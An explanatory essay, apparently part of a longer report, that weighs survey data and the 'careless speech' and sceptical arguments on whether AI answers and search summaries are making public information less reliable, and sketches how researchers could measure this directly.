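Stack Overflow is only one website, and it is much harder to tell whether whole populations are worse informed than before. Measuring how many people get answers from AI is easy because survey organisations ask about it regularly.

### How many people get answers from AI

In 2025, 7% of online news consumers used AI assistants to get news, as did 15% of those under 25. The EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) reports these figures from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford. The institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) put the figures a year later at 10% overall and 17% in the youngest age group. Only 1% of people called AI their main source of news.

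Far more people use AI for other kinds of information. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports the latest results of a yearly survey in six countries.

| Used generative AI in the past week | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For any purpose | 18% | 34% | 51% |
| To get information | 11% | 24% | 38% |
| To get news | 3% | 6% | 9% |

AI summaries reach people who never chose to use AI. In the same survey, 57% had seen or used an AI-generated answer in a search engine in the past week. In the United States, 60% of adults say they read such summaries, including 72% of those under 30, and another 10% aren't sure whether they do, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries*. By contrast, 9% of American adults get news from chatbots often or sometimes, and 75% never do, according to an August 2025 survey reported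 in Pew's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*.

So the audits of news answers cover a use of AI that is still uncommon. If AI is changing what the public believes, it is more likely doing so through everyday questions about health, history or consumer rights.

### The case for alarm

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, describe the concern about unintended errors most fully. They call the problem "careless speech" and consider obvious hallucinations less dangerous than confident-sounding answers that are slightly wrong, oversimplified or one-sided.

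An answer counts as careless speech if it responds to a factual question, comes across as fact, and has at least one of seven faults. It may contain a false statement, draw on a single school of thought, omit important context, give no sign of uncertainty or cite no sources. It may also cite sources it isn't based on, or summarise its sources wrongly. In one example, from December 2023, someone asked Microsoft's Bing why Boris Johnson had been indicted. Johnson has never been indicted, but Bing described a scandal and linked to a real *Financial Times* article about the separate troubles of Johnson and Donald Trump.

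Developers want a model to be helpful, safe and profitable as well as accurate, so some errors will remain. The error rates in published audits support this.

Wachter and colleagues then argue that people will believe the errors, because fluent language suggests a speaker who understands the subject and the disclaimers are easy to miss. Experiments on over-reliance support this argument, at least for people who get no feedback.

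They also expect most of the errors to go uncorrected, because only an expert would notice them. A model can produce a summary in seconds, but checking it takes knowledge and time, which teachers and scientists have less and less of.

The final argument is that errors accumulate. A wrong answer misinforms one person at first, but then people repeat it, websites copy it and developers train new models on it. Wachter and colleagues expect this to weaken shared knowledge and the habit of testing claims. They also expect the majority's account of history to crowd out others, because models tend to reproduce what their training text repeats most. Safety rules could make this worse, for instance by preventing a model from discussing a genocide.

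The last step in the argument, that information has become less reliable overall, has the least evidence behind it. Small errors don't necessarily add up. If one person dates a treaty a year too early and another dates it a year too late, friends who hear both dates may look it up. Errors do more lasting damage when everyone gets the same one, so the argument depends heavily on how much models' mistakes overlap. They do overlap, but nobody can use the correlation between models' errors on a benchmark to calculate how quickly public knowledge is becoming less accurate.

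The argument also largely leaves out what people would have read otherwise. AI can compare favourably with those alternatives, as chatbots did in NPR's test of foreign propaganda, although AI summaries did not.

The broad definition of careless speech is another difficulty. It can include a correct answer that has no source or hedge, and by the same standard it could include much of any newspaper or textbook. Wachter and colleagues accept that people can reasonably disagree about whether a given answer qualifies. A rise in careless speech alone would therefore not show that people held more false beliefs.

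### The case against

Simon, Altay and Mercier make the best-known sceptical argument in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023). They argue that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown, mainly because false content was never scarce. Anyone who wanted a conspiracy theory could already find one for free, while good journalism often sits behind a paywall. Yet the average internet user reads very little misinformation. A small, very active group reads most of it, and its members differ from other users in their partisanship and distrust of institutions, not in their access to it.

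On this view, demand limits the effect of producing more falsehoods. Extra supply would matter only if many people were looking for falsehoods they couldn't find, or if people had attention to spare. Simon, Altay and Mercier see no evidence of such unmet demand, and attention is finite.

"Misinformation reloaded? Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown" disputes the worry that AI will make falsehoods more convincing. It argues that most people get their news from a handful of familiar outlets, so they would never see the improved falsehoods. AI can also help those outlets. Because people read so much more reliable news than misinformation, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increased the appeal of reliable news before the harm outweighed the benefit. Generative AI can personalise falsehoods, but it doesn't reduce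 the main expense, which is reaching people, and targeted political messages have had small effects.

These are good arguments about propaganda, but they mostly don't address careless speech. Someone who asks a chatbot how long cooked rice keeps wants the truth, not misinformation, and receives any errors along with it. The 20-to-100 calculation doesn't address this either, because it assumes that falsehoods appear in sources few people read, and a majority of people now see AI summaries.

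Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge this gap. They list the unintended generation of plausible falsehoods as a separate worry and set it aside, partly because the models were changing so fast. They comment briefly that they see no clear route by which such mistakes could spread from well-meaning users and put society at significant risk. Invented citations have since spread from chatbots to reference lists and from there to other papers, so at least one route exists, but it is still unclear whether the risk to society is significant. They also expected publishers' own rules to keep most AI errors out of the news, but the *Chicago Sun-Times* reading list shows that those rules can fail.

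They acknowledge that their evidence comes mostly from rich democracies with many competing media outlets. The Reuters Institute found that much of the recent growth in chatbot use for news came from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America, and from Southern and Eastern Europe. The argument may therefore be weakest in some of the places where use is growing fastest.

The claim about familiar sources also needs updating. When news breaks, 36% of Americans go first to their preferred news organisation, 28% to a search engine and 19% to social media, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans turn to news organizations, search engines and social media*. In 2018 the figures were 54%, 15% and 9%, according to Mediaite's *Overhyped?*. PRSA's *Breaking News Paths* (2026) notes that Pew added three answer options between the two surveys, including AI chatbots. The new options may explain part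 of the fall for news organisations by drawing respondents away from them, but they can't explain why search engines and social media rose.

Only 1% turn first to a chatbot for breaking news. Someone who starts with a search engine may still see an AI summary, although the Reuters Institute found that Google restricts these summaries in searches about the latest events.

### Whether the predictions held

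The sceptics have a reasonable record so far. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) looked back at the 2024 elections and concluded that the large effects people had predicted from generative AI did not happen, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. Simon and Altay were among the sceptics, so they were judging a debate in which they had taken a side. The result also concerns elections, where the main fear was deliberate manipulation, so it is weak evidence about whether people have picked up wrong ideas about medicine or tax.

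In late 2025 Simon predicted that more people would use AI as a gateway to information in 2026, and they did. He now writes of a broader transformation of the information environment. This fits his earlier scepticism, because people can change where they get information without the information getting worse. But the change also supports a premise of the more alarmed view. Wachter and colleagues' warning about history depends on people increasingly asking models factual questions, and 18% of people in Simon's six countries had done so in the past week.

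Their main prediction is hard to test because it has no date or threshold. They say the harms will become apparent only over time and will be hard to measure. That may be true, but it means an absence of visible damage in 2026 would not be evidence for or against the prediction.

The Reuters Institute found that 18% of the heaviest news consumers use chatbots for news, compared with 7% of people who get news once a day. Heavy consumers have a better chance of noticing a chatbot's mistake because they see other reports of the same events. Across 27 markets, 9% of people used chatbots for news, and a little under half of them (4% of all respondents) said they always or often clicked through to the original source, though people tend to overstate such habits. Still, chatbot users were more likely than users of search or social media to give verifying the news as a reason for clicking.

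### Trust in the news

Even if most people are no worse informed, AI errors could do harm by making them trust good sources less. Trust in news fell in 2026 to 37% of people across 48 markets, the lowest figure since the Reuters Institute began measuring in 2015, according to the University of Oxford. It fell in 29 of those markets. These figures don't link the fall to AI. If AI errors were a major cause, trust should have fallen most where people use chatbots most. This would be worth checking country by country, though a match would show only a correlation.

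In a BBC survey of 2,000 people in the UK, quoted by the trade publication Press Gazette, 35% agreed that the news source should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news. The BBC concludes that an error in an AI summary can reduce confidence in the outlet named beside it. This is plausible, but the question was about responsibility rather than trust. Someone can think the BBC should answer for an inaccurate summary and still trust its own reporting as much as before. When the survey asked about responsibility in another way, 36% said AI providers should ensure that answers are accurate, 31% wanted the government or regulators to set rules, and 23% said news providers should carry responsibility for content associated with their name.

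An experiment could settle this fairly cheaply. Researchers would show some people an accurate summary of a story and others a distorted one, name the outlet for half of each group, and then ask everyone how much they trust the outlet. If the distorted summary lowered trust only when it carried the outlet's name, the BBC would be right. Participants would have to learn that the distorted summary was wrong, because otherwise they would have no reason to blame anyone.

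When the broadcasters published their audit, the EBU's media director, Jean Philip De Tender, warned that people who don't know what to trust end up "trusting nothing at all". This was a prediction, since the audit measured errors, not trust. Wachter and colleagues have the opposite concern, that people will believe too much.

Surveys suggest that each fear may apply to different people. The Reuters Institute found that only 20% of the public trust news from chatbots, but 44% of users do, compared with 17% of everyone else. In Simon's nine-country results, 75% of those who had used AI for factual questions trusted the answers. People may use chatbots because they already trust them, or come to trust them after good experiences, and a single survey can't show which. More people said they use AI for speed and ease (64%) than for more reliable information (21%).

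Some evidence suggests that people can come to doubt true information, but from causes other than confabulation and bias. Simon, Altay and Mercier cite limited evidence that politicians benefit from dismissing genuine recordings or reports as fake. They also cite Hameleers (2023), which suggests that excessive warnings about misinformation can reduce trust in accurate news. If so, warnings about AI could be causing some of the loss of trust that people blame on AI itself.

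### What a direct measure would need

The Reuters Institute and Pew figures can't show whether information has become less reliable overall, because they measure what people use and whom they trust, not whether what people read was true or whether they believed it.

A direct measure would follow a fixed sample of people for years, including people who never use AI. It would record what they read, from every source, and check a random selection of the claims. Most of the AI audits cover only part of this. Suppose a share s of people's reading moves from older sources to AI. If nothing else changes, then

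change in average accuracy = s × (accuracy of AI − accuracy of what it replaced)

Suppose AI answers that are 90% accurate replace older sources for 10% of the information people use. If the older sources were 95% accurate, average accuracy falls by half a percentage point. If they were only 85% accurate, it rises by the same amount. An audit of AI answers alone can't distinguish these cases, however large it is.

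A change of half a percentage point is also hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of telling 95% from 94.5%, researchers would need to check about 31,000 independent claims in each round. Collecting that many is feasible. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) drew on 5,119 members of a standing panel, and a group that size would need to supply about six claims each, or somewhat more because each person tends to read the same few sources. Checking the claims would be harder. An AI grader that misjudges 2% of them has an error rate four times the size of the change, which is tolerable only if it makes the same kinds of error every year.

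People don't believe everything they read, so the panel would also have to answer factual questions and say how sure they were. The questions should cover what people ordinarily need to know, and researchers should choose them before seeing how AI answers them, because a test made up of known AI errors would be almost certain to find harm. To test the careless-speech argument in full, researchers would also need to ask whether people knew the main competing views on a subject and how settled it was.

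Even if reliability had clearly declined, researchers would need a comparison group to attribute the decline to AI, because politics and social media change over the same years. France offered a partial comparison in March 2026, when it was the only market in the Reuters Institute's survey where Google had not introduced AI Overviews. But French people could still use chatbots, and France differs from its neighbours in other ways. A randomised trial would be more convincing. Agarwal and Sen have already randomised whether people saw Overviews to measure the effect on clicks, and a longer trial of the same kind could test what people know at the end.
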